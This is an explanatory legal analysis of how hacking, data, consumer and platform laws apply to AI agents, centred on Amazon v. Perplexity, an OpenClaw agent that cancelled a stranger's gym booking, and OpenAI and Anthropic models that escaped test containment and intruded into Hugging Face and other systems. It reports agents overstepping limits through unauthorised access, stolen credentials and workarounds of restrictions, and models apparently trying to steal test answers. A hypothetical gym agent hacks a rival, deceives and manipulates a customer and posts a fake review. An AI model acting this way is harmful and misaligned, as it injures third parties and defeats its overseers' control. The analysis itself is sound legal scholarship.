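# How far existing computer misuse, data protection, consumer and platform laws reach dangerous AI capabilities

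## What do these laws forbid, and where does a dangerous AI capability fit?

Most countries have no statute written for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The European Union's AI Act is the main exception. When such a model breaks into a server or manipulates a customer, police, regulators and lawyers turn first to existing statutes on hacking, personal data, consumer sales and online platforms, which legislators passed without AI in mind. The US Congress passed its first hacking statute in 1984, and the UK Parliament followed in 1990.

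The two harms that matter most here are autonomous cyberoffence and manipulation. Autonomous cyberoffence is hacking by an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions on its own. The agent finds and exploits weaknesses in a computer system without a person directing each step. Manipulation is steering what people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness such as fear, grief or loneliness.

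A capability is something a model could do, whereas existing statutes mostly apply to acts, harms, uses of personal data and commercial practices. They therefore usually apply only after something has happened. For most purposes, a company that owns a model able to break into a bank commits no offence until the model interacts with a bank's systems.

Drug companies, by contrast, must show that a product is safe enough before they sell it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British AI policy, makes this comparison and calls for similar duties on the developers of the most powerful models. It argues that developers are better placed than their customers to judge what a model can do, and that only developers can adjust its training data or teach it to refuse harmful requests. Existing law contains a few early checks of this kind. Britain has an offence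 of making or supplying hacking tools, companies that hold personal data must keep it secure, and some online services must reduce risks in advance.

### Four families of law

Computer misuse law forbids getting into a computer or its data without permission. The American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), appears in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Britain passed its Computer Misuse Act after a failed prosecution. Hackers got into the Duke of Edinburgh's electronic mail in 1984, and prosecutors tried a forgery statute and lost. The case exposed the lack of any British law against hacking, according to the law firm Lawtons in *What is the Computer Misuse Act?* Police and prosecutors enforce these laws, though an American victim with losses of at least $5,000 in a year can also sue. Prosecutors must prove a state of mind, called the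 fault element. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, obliges states to criminalise access without right "when committed intentionally".

Data protection law governs the handling of information about identifiable people. In the EU and the UK it mainly binds the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that controllers must be open about how they use data, have a lawful ground for using it, and use it only in ways people would reasonably expect. Specialist authorities such as Britain's Information Commissioner enforce the rules. They can find a breach without proving that anyone meant harm, although deliberate or careless conduct affects fines.

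Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive practices: business conduct that misleads consumers, or causes them serious harm they cannot reasonably avoid. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it in the United States, and competition and consumer authorities do so in Britain and Australia. The core civil prohibitions do not depend on intent. Nor do they depend on the technology. Ritchie and colleagues note that the British ban on misleading commercial practices applies whether or not AI produced the misleading material. (Parliament has since moved that ban into a newer statute.)

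Platform law both protects and imposes duties on intermediaries, the services that carry, host or help people find material made by others. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 provision, shields them from much liability for what other people post. British, EU and Australian statutes impose duties on them, under regulators such as Ofcom in Britain and the eSafety Commissioner in Australia. Those duties seldom depend on intent, but knowledge can matter. In the EU, a host that learns of illegal material and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. Regulators can also pursue the person who posted the material. *Australia's Approach to Addressing AI-Enabled Crime* (Fitriani, 2026) describes how eSafety took Anthony Rotondo to court in 2023 over deepfake pornography and takedown orders he had ignored, about a year before Australia amended its Criminal Code to cover such material.

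### Acts, states of mind and defendants

Lawyers divide most crimes into an act and a fault element (*actus reus* and *mens rea*), and the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, follows this division. Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it is. Someone who opens a colleague's file in the honest belief that she is allowed to has done the act but lacks the required knowledge.

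Section 3, on impairing a computer, is wider because recklessness is enough, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk that harm will follow. This matters a good deal for AI because few people who run an agent intend it to hack anything, but a growing number know that it might.

A criminal case ends in punishment, so the prosecutor must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, a victim or regulator seeks compensation, a penalty or a court order, typically on the balance of probabilities and often without having to prove any state of mind. Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can explain. Its makers would have a weak defence if they argued that they could not have foreseen the accident, because even a very small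 risk can count as foreseeable and the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable. They would do better to show that they had taken every reasonable precaution.

The same words in the CFAA govern both prosecutions and private lawsuits. American judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour (the rule of lenity), so they also do this when a company sues under the Act.

The software itself cannot be the defendant in any of these cases. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, considered an AI shopping assistant in August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read that word as covering people and companies. They held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that on the facts before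 them the user had done the accessing. They limited the ruling to those facts and left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing the computer. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

English law reaches the same conclusion on different grounds. AI has no legal personality, the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts and answer claims in its own name. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal panel, also starts from that premise and adds that people and businesses can still be liable for harm linked to AI. Legislators could change this, as legal systems have granted a form of personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. The Law Commission sees a possible benefit in granting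 it to AI, since someone would always be answerable, and an obvious danger, since developers could use their own product to avoid liability.

For now, a claimant or prosecutor has to bring a case against a person or a company. That could be the user who gives the agent its task, the deployer that uses a model in a service, the developer that builds the model, or the host that carries its output. Several firms may help build and run one system. In the Law Commission's example of a diagnostic system for patients, the healthcare provider can stop using the system at any time but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the training data has no contact with patients but may have greatly influenced the result.

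Companies raise the further problem of corporate attribution, which is deciding when an act or state of mind counts as the company's own. In England a company is generally guilty only if the law can attribute a human being's acts and state of mind to it. American doctrine is broader, but *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame through AI systems, argues that it also requires a culpable human. Its example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, after which prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the safety driver. The paper warns that blame can fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had.

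### Three situations

The most familiar case under existing law is a person using AI to commit a wrong. The user supplies the intent and the AI is an instrument. The remaining question is whether anyone else shares the blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crime through AI agents, suggests new laws under which developers would have to make agents that follow the law, deployers could be strictly liable for agents that do not, and users would have to avoid unlawful ones.

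Liability is harder to establish when an agent goes beyond its user's request. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements sell better and starts making them, and no employee checks. The relevant British offence requires that the maker of the statement knew it was false or was reckless about it, and nobody at the company knew. Recklessness would mean that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which is hard to show if careful testing had found no such behaviour. A claim of ignorance probably becomes less believable with each public report of an agent misbehaving.

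In the remaining situation, a developer's own model acts during testing, with no outside user. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the AI repository Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed incidents of its own. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a commentary by Mike Masnick, some of Anthropic's prompts told the models that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration error had left real systems reachable. Masnick reports a general view that neither company is likely to have violated the CFAA, partly because no human decided to break in.

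Robert Morris did not mean to cause an outage either when his worm took down part of the early internet in 1988. But he had deliberately released a program built to enter other people's machines, and the appeal court upheld his conviction, holding that intending the access was enough.

### One example under all four families

Suppose a gym chain runs its customer service on an AI agent built on another company's frontier model. A manager tells the agent to reduce cancellations. A member writes to cancel because she has joined a rival gym. The agent finds a flaw in the rival's booking system, uses it to get in, and reads in her file that she joined after a divorce. It tells her, falsely, that the rival is about to close, and adds that her friends at the old gym would miss her. Then it posts a fake review of the rival on a review site. Nobody at the chain knows the agent has done any of this.

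The agent entered the rival's system without permission, which completes the act required by computer misuse law, but the fault element is missing. Under section 1 of the British Act, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and the manager only wanted fewer cancellations. The case would be far stronger with evidence that the manager had seen the agent do this before and kept it running.

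Data protection law seems more likely to apply. The chain used the agent to process members' data for its own purposes, so it is probably the controller, and it has no lawful ground for using a stolen note about a divorce. Its lawyers could still argue that the chain never "decided" on a use that nobody there had thought of. The rival may also have to explain the flaw in its booking system to the regulator.

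The false claim about the rival closing is the easiest part for a regulator to act against. The chain's own customer service told a consumer something untrue to keep her money, and a consumer regulator need not show that anyone intended to mislead her. The appeal to her friendships is harder because it may not be false. A regulator would have to treat it as unfair, and a few months of gym fees may not count as serious harm.

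The review site is an intermediary, carrying someone else's fake review. American law would probably protect it, while European or British rules might require it to act once it knew of the fake review. It is much less clear whether the gym chain or the model's developer could claim similar protection, since the protection covers material made by others and here the model composed the words.

The developer supplied the capability and is the hardest party to reach under any of the four kinds of law. Even less of the law applies if the same break-in starts in the developer's test environment, and the model gets out by mistake and reaches the rival's real server. Consumer and platform law no longer apply, because there is no member to deceive and no review. The remaining issues are an intrusion that nobody intended and, if the model read personal files, a data protection question.

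### Two starting views

Some argue that existing law already covers AI because it is technology-neutral, meaning that it defines the wrong without specifying the tool. Australia is the clearest case. Fitriani explains that it has no broad AI crimes statute and relies on general offences such as unauthorised access and data interference, chiefly under a Criminal Code that dates from 1995. The Australian Government's *AI and Australian law* matches each common AI harm with the laws that may apply to it, from privacy and product liability to directors' duties. Such laws still apply when the technology changes, and businesses cannot escape liability by blaming the AI. The Australian Government warns, for example, that employers "cannot shift liability to AI systems". Supporters can also argue, as the Law Commission concedes, that plenty of harm done by humans leads to no liability either, so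 a gap is not automatically a defect.

The opposing school holds that legislators wrote these laws for human decision-makers. Sokhansanj argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, that AI agents are straining that assumption, and that Congress may need to act. Ritchie and colleagues raise a similar concern about British equality law, which was largely built around human decisions, and add that discriminatory intent may be harder to prove against an algorithm. The US Justice Department has long prosecuted people who break into private networks, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). But CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) found lawmakers and lawyers still debating in October whether to use the CFAA, FTC rules or a new statute against AI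 companies.

The two schools are partly discussing different laws. The Australian list mentions criminal law once, in a single conditional line, and most of the rest consists of duties that bind an organisation whatever its staff intended. Sokhansanj is writing about hacking offences, where intent is central. The two schools disagree most over a break-in that seriously harms a company but deceives no consumer and exposes no personal data.

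## Who is the hacker when a person uses AI to get into a computer?

A person who intentionally uses AI to break into a computer is clearly the hacker. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a program that tries leaked passwords against a hospital's staff portal. He runs it, one password works, and he reads some patient files. Federal prosecutors in the US would most likely charge him with unauthorised access under section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA.

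Prosecutors would have to prove five things: that the defendant accessed a computer, meaning he entered the system or some part of it; that he did so intentionally; that he had no authorisation or went beyond what he had; that he obtained information, which includes just reading it; and that the computer was "protected". SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) defines a protected computer as any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. In practice, that covers almost anything connected to the internet. The basic offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if he did it for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

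None of these elements depends on how the program came to exist, so the man would be in the same position if he had written it himself or bought it from a friend. Handing the whole job to an AI agent would not help him either. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit took the view that the agent was a tool and its user did the accessing. That view helped the company that made the agent, but it would hurt a user who told an agent to break in. Federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself, which makes it hard to argue that the software, rather than its user, was responsible.

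### Cases against people who used AI

Japanese authorities have treated the person using the AI as the offender. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court found Ryuki Hayashi guilty of creating malware. He had no background in computing and pieced the code together from the answers of several chatbots. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four. Because the offence was making the malware, prosecutors did not have to show that he had attacked anyone with it. In February 2025 Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of unauthorised access and computer fraud. The boys allegedly used ChatGPT to improve a program that logged in to the phone company Rakuten Mobile with other people's passwords, then opened phone lines and sold them.

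Police in New South Wales charged a man in 2025 over the downloading of thousands of documents from the state's online court registry. ChatGPT allegedly wrote the scraper, a program that collects pages automatically. A scraping case usually depends on whether the person was allowed to collect the documents, and ChatGPT's role in writing the program doesn't affect that.

In Microsoft's civil suit against a group it calls Storm-2139, the AI itself was the target. Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, with the CFAA among its claims. It alleged that the group had used stolen customer credentials to enter its AI services, disabled safety features and resold the access to people who made, among other things, sexual images of celebrities. An early court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, in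 Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Using a stolen credential is about as clear a case of missing authorisation as the CFAA offers, and Microsoft's difficulty was finding the defendants.

AI does change the evidence. Prosecutors in hacking cases normally have to infer what a defendant intended and whether he knew he had no permission. A timestamped prompt can show both, and investigators can recover it from the suspect's devices or get it from the AI company with a warrant. American prosecutors have already used prompts as evidence in a case outside hacking. Their 2025 complaint over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles described what the suspect had asked ChatGPT. Logs are less useful when the user hides his purpose, as Hayashi reportedly did by asking chatbots for harmless-looking pieces. A log can also clear a user by showing that he asked for something innocent and the agent went further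 on its own.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the federal laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud against "anyone who utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally. The directive is in section 4 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The section expressly covers people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully and then use the data for criminal or other unlawful purposes. It affects which cases prosecutors pick, but it adds no offence and changes no element of an existing one, which only Congress could do.

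The order threatens to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, but it treats developers differently. Section 3 sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most cyber-capable models, and it says that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

### When the user is welcome and the agent is not

Section 1030 is harder to apply when the user is entitled to use a site and the site's owner objects only to the software. The leading case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's own computer. It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon from inside the user's password-protected account.

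Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch that it would not allow this. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves, for instance through a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software to a website. Perplexity declined to send one for the Assistant. Amazon alleged that it therefore could not tell the Assistant from a human shopper, and in November 2025 it sued under the CFAA and California's equivalent statute.

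On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, against Perplexity. Search Engine Journal quotes her finding of strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that the order barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's protected systems and from using any accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to delete the customer data its agent had collected there. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to begin.

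Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016). Power ran a website that let people see their social media accounts in one place, and its users gave it their Facebook logins. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, Power carried on, and the court held that its access was unauthorised from then on. Power needed permission from the users, who controlled their own pages, and also from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. The court compared Power to a man who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw him out, and the friend's permission does not entitle him to come back.

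On that reasoning Amazon had a strong case, because it had refused permission in advance and objected again when Perplexity went ahead. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied the *Power Ventures* framework to AI agents before.

### Why the Ninth Circuit said the user did it

The appeal depended on whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers at all, a question Chesney had dealt with briefly. The judges considered this before asking whether Perplexity had authorisation, and the answer depended on how the information travelled.

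Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle. Her computer's browser loads an Amazon page. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction for navigating the site. The Assistant follows it in her browser, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never exchange messages with Amazon's servers.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to the autofill feature that enters a shopper's address at checkout, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers, unlike autofill, controlled where the Assistant went next, so the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's own. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself, Stockopedia reported.

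The panel, Tung included, sided with Perplexity on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith relied on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Under that definition, the user entered Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter them just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Smith also cited the rule of lenity and the concern that, under Amazon's theory, ordinary shoppers might face criminal charges as Perplexity's conspirators or accomplices.

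That reasoning explains how the court could distinguish *Power Ventures* without overruling it. The 2016 judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook, and spent nearly all their analysis on authorisation. The facts also differed, because Power's own systems directly caused messages to go out on Facebook, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains, while Comet's traffic went through the user's machine. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes an earlier California trial court ruling, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, about a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to users. The Assistant did more than collect data passively, but, as with the extension, its developer's servers did not contact the platform's.

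The ruling is least convincing on California's statute. That law covers anyone who accesses a computer without permission or causes someone or something else to do so, and it defines access broadly enough to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for what to do on Amazon's site, which looks much like causing input. The panel acknowledged that the definition may be wider, but held that the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the user.

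Amazon also failed to persuade the judges that it needed urgent protection. They considered a worse shopping experience an abstract harm and thought the evidence of a cybersecurity risk was limited. The court refused Amazon's further request in September, and the case has gone back to the district court.

### What the ruling leaves open

The judges were ruling on a preliminary injunction, so they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that a private claim requires, or whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence). In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

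Most importantly for AI agents, they left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be the one gaining entry. Cooley reads this as covering agents with greater autonomy and agents that communicate more directly with a website's servers. Those are different things, since a highly autonomous agent could run entirely on the user's laptop, and an agent running in a data centre could follow orders step by step.

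Many agents already run on the developer's systems. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a commentary published by a Harvard law journal, gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. If a user asked such an agent to buy a kettle, the request would reach Amazon from the developer's systems. The developer might then be the one accessing Amazon, and *Power Ventures* would apply in full, including its holding on cease-and-desist letters. Whether the same errand for the same shopper is a federal crime could then depend on where the software runs. That seems hard to defend as a rule of criminal law, and companies can easily design around it.

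The ruling also shifts the legal question to the user. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where users stand if Perplexity is not responsible, and whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users. The judges clearly did not want shoppers to become criminals, but whether shoppers are legally safe depends on authorisation, which the panel did not decide.

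### Gates and permission

*Van Buren* is the main authority on that element. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database, but department policy forbade using it for that purpose. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of the computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files, folders or databases. Looking at information he is allowed to see does not count, even if his reason is improper.

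In *Van Buren*, Justice Barrett described this as a question of whether the gates are up or down. In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, Kerr (2021), a leading scholar of computer crime, called the decision a major victory for a narrow reading of the statute. But Barrett did not say whether only technical barriers count as gates, as ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reports. If written rules count too, a great deal of everyday behaviour online might be criminal.

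The Ninth Circuit has since also narrowed the statute in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, which held that collecting data open to the general public is not access without authorisation, because people can lack permission to enter a site only if it has some barrier, typically a password. But the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

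An Amazon account may not be the kind of barrier at issue in these cases. The password in *Power Ventures* protected private messages, and the database in *Van Buren* was sensitive. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a June 2026 post in Reason, Kerr points out that many shopping sites ask for an account mainly to track customers, target advertisements or calculate shipping. He sees this as an important issue in the case.

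### Should a user's agent count as authorised?

Kerr first proposed an agency test for shared passwords in 2016. Under this test, someone who logs in with another person's credentials has that person's permission to enter, but only while acting on that person's behalf. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect his students' assignments, and when she did so, she legally counted as him. He contrasts her with a man who bought a customer's password to a lending website and used it to enrich himself, which put him in no better a legal position than someone who had stolen it.

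Wu extends the idea to AI, arguing that courts should presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's right of entry, wherever the agent runs. The platform could rebut the presumption by showing that the developer had used the session for its own ends, such as gathering data through a shopper's login for a separate commercial project. Ordinary agency law already works this way, giving an agent authority only for the principal's task and whatever is necessary or incidental to it.

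The argument for the presumption draws on *Van Buren*. If breaking a website's terms is not a federal crime, then choosing software the site objects to should not be one either. Amazon objected to the shopper's choice of software, but her password was still valid. Wu likewise treats Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant as a means of finishing errands that users had requested. The argument also relies on fair notice, since criminal liability should not depend on facts a shopper has no way of knowing, such as which machine her agent runs on or whether the platform has objected to it. Wu adds that Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which makes purchases on other retailers' sites, so a rule that let any platform turn an agent's visit into a crime would eventually apply to Amazon as well.

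Platforms see the issue as control over their own computers. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon said the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". News/Media Alliance (2026), an association of news publishers, had filed a brief supporting Amazon. A platform can see the requests that reach its servers but not what the user asked the agent for. Wu acknowledges this difficulty but argues that a platform can examine suspicious requests and obtain the rest in litigation. This remedy is slow against software that can send thousands of requests a minute, and it helps very little if the software hides that it is an agent.

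Platforms can also close the accounts of users who break the rules, block automated traffic and sue for breach of contract. Amazon's terms allow it to terminate accounts over prohibited agents, but the record contains no sign that it has terminated any Perplexity user's account. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, says large companies too often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones that make useful tools. Goldman is more torn, because he thinks website operators need the power to keep out hostile visitors but will also claim more of it than they should.

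For shopping, the presumption seems the better rule. A purchase the customer wanted, made through her own account, is very different from hacking, and a retailer that dislikes the method can close the account. But Wu's proposed exception, which applies when the developer pursues its own interests, does not directly address an agent that pursues the user's interests by means the user never approved.

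### The gym booking

An Australian who works for a company that sells AI products asked his own AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. Reporters identified him only as Andrew. The assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on Anthropic's model Claude.

The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes the incident as the country's first known autonomous cyberattack. The agent found that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this on the person at the top of the waitlist. The cancellation went through, moving Andrew from fourth place to third. He asked the agent to undo it, but the system returned an error. The agent reported what it had done, apologised and said it should have used a dry run.

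Australian law would govern a real prosecution, but the elements of the American offence show where the difficulty lies. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Andrew is the person who accessed the gym's system. OpenClaw usually runs on the user's own machine and gets its directions from a model elsewhere, an arrangement much like Comet's. So Anthropic, like Perplexity, would have supplied instructions without itself accessing the system.

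The presumption about authorisation would not protect Andrew, because he had no right to cancel a stranger's place and could not pass on a right he did not have. But it is not certain that the access was unauthorised. The booking system had no check on cancelling other people's reservations, so if only technical barriers count, there was arguably no barrier to breach. A court might well be reluctant to accept that, since it would reward anyone who found a badly built website. It is also doubtful that the agent "obtained information" in any important sense. Cancelling a booking fits more naturally under the CFAA's separate offences of damaging a computer. One of these covers reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

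Intent is the larger obstacle. A prosecutor would have to show that Andrew meant to get into a part of the system that was closed to him, not just that he meant the agent to visit the site. He asked for a better place on a waitlist, and people often move up when others drop out or a gym adds places. His attempt to reverse the cancellation, which the log would presumably show, also suggests that he did not mean to displace anyone, though a prosecutor might argue that moving up always means someone else moving down. The case against him would be stronger if he had told the agent to get him in by any means necessary. American courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if he knew it, but that doctrine substitutes only for knowledge, and section 1030(a)(2) requires intention.

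Andrew apparently set the assistant up for himself, so there was no separate deployer. If a company had offered it to gym members as a booking service, its staff would have known even less about this request than Andrew did. OpenClaw's developers built a general-purpose tool and did not know of Andrew. Anthropic trained the model, but nobody there chose to cancel a booking at an Australian gym. Its staff may well know that agents sometimes break into systems, but that general awareness is not an intention to enter this one. It would probably matter more in a negligence claim.

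Judge John Hinderaker asked at the *Perplexity* hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The judges did not need to answer, because they held that the Assistant was a tool and not a person under the statute. The question seems more relevant in the gym case, where the software alone decided to cancel the booking, but even a firm conclusion that it had intent would not provide a defendant.

Andrew would be in a weaker position if it happened again, because he now knows what the agent will do to get him into a class.

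## Did OpenAI break United States law when its models hacked Hugging Face?

Unlike in the gym case, no outside user had made a request when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had built the models, set their task and run the computers they started from. Even so, it probably did not commit the main federal hacking offences, because each requires someone who intended the access or the damage, and no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI intended either.

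### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a public benchmark in which an AI agent must find and exploit a weakness in a program, to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) said in a statement on 21 July that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. It said it had also left off the classifiers, the filters that stop dangerous cyber activity in its public products, to measure the models' maximum capability.

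OpenAI meant to contain the models, which had no direct internet access and whose only way out was a tool for installing software packages. According to KQED, OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to break out of containment.

The agents got out through that tool. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 automated actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. The only customer content they read was some records of search queries and five datasets that seem to relate to such tests. They also took credentials and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They used four accounts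 on other companies' services along the way.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which mentions a report to law enforcement, but it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's first alert to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July. But *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the California attorney general's claim that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In both accounts, nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion while it was happening.

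However, some staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have and passing messages through an unintended channel. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the affected system and testing resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know how significant the messages were.

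Anthropic then reviewed its own test records and found that Claude models had intruded into the production systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note from the law firm Ballard Spahr. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and it blamed a configuration error. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

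### Taking information: section 1030(a)(2)

Most elements of the basic hacking offence are easy to establish against OpenAI. Hugging Face's servers are protected computers, and the agents obtained information from them. Authorisation, the hard question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, is simple here because the agents used stolen credentials and security flaws to enter systems closed to the public. They had no permission even if only technical barriers count.

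If the agents were tools, it is also fairly clear that OpenAI used them to access Hugging Face's systems. The Ninth Circuit attributed the Assistant's visits to the shopper whose browser made them. ExploitGym had no comparable user, and the agents ran on OpenAI's infrastructure. Some of their traffic passed through a sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, but OpenAI could hardly argue that this customer did the hacking.

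The remaining question is whether the access was intentional. The 1984 statute punished anyone who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation, and in 1986 Congress changed this to "intentionally". The Senate committee explained that it wanted to reach people with a clear intent to enter someone else's files, and to exclude mistaken, inadvertent or careless entry. Entry that results from a badly contained experiment belongs in the careless category.

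OpenAI intended its models to attack the programs it had given them. A prosecutor might argue that it intended hacking, since it told the models to hack, but a bank that hires a security firm to attack its own network does not intend an attack on another bank.

Evidence of what particular people knew would help the prosecutor, because federal courts sometimes treat a person as intending a result that he knows is practically certain. The case would be much stronger if messages showed that a manager knew the agents were entering other companies' systems and let the tests continue. The agents did reach other systems before July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, describes a civil complaint that lists a May attack on RubyGems, a public store of software packages. That attack came to light only after July, and it is not clear that anyone at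 OpenAI recognised it at the time.

Anthropic is protected for the same reason. Its staff wanted the models to break into the machines they targeted, but presumably believed those machines were part of the exercise. Someone with that mistaken belief does not intend to enter a stranger's computer. For the government websites, section 1030(a)(3) is also relevant. It covers access to non-public federal computers even when the intruder obtains nothing, but it too requires intentional access, and it does not cover pages open to everyone.

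### Causing damage: section 1030(a)(5)

Three further offences deal with damage, and they differ in what the defendant must have intended.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, code or command | Intention |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation | Recklessness |
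| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation | None, but the access must cause both damage and loss |

Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Hugging Face probably suffered damage because it had to rebuild the machines that the agents had taken over, although it found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Copying files less clearly counts as damage, because American courts have disagreed about whether copying impairs the original.

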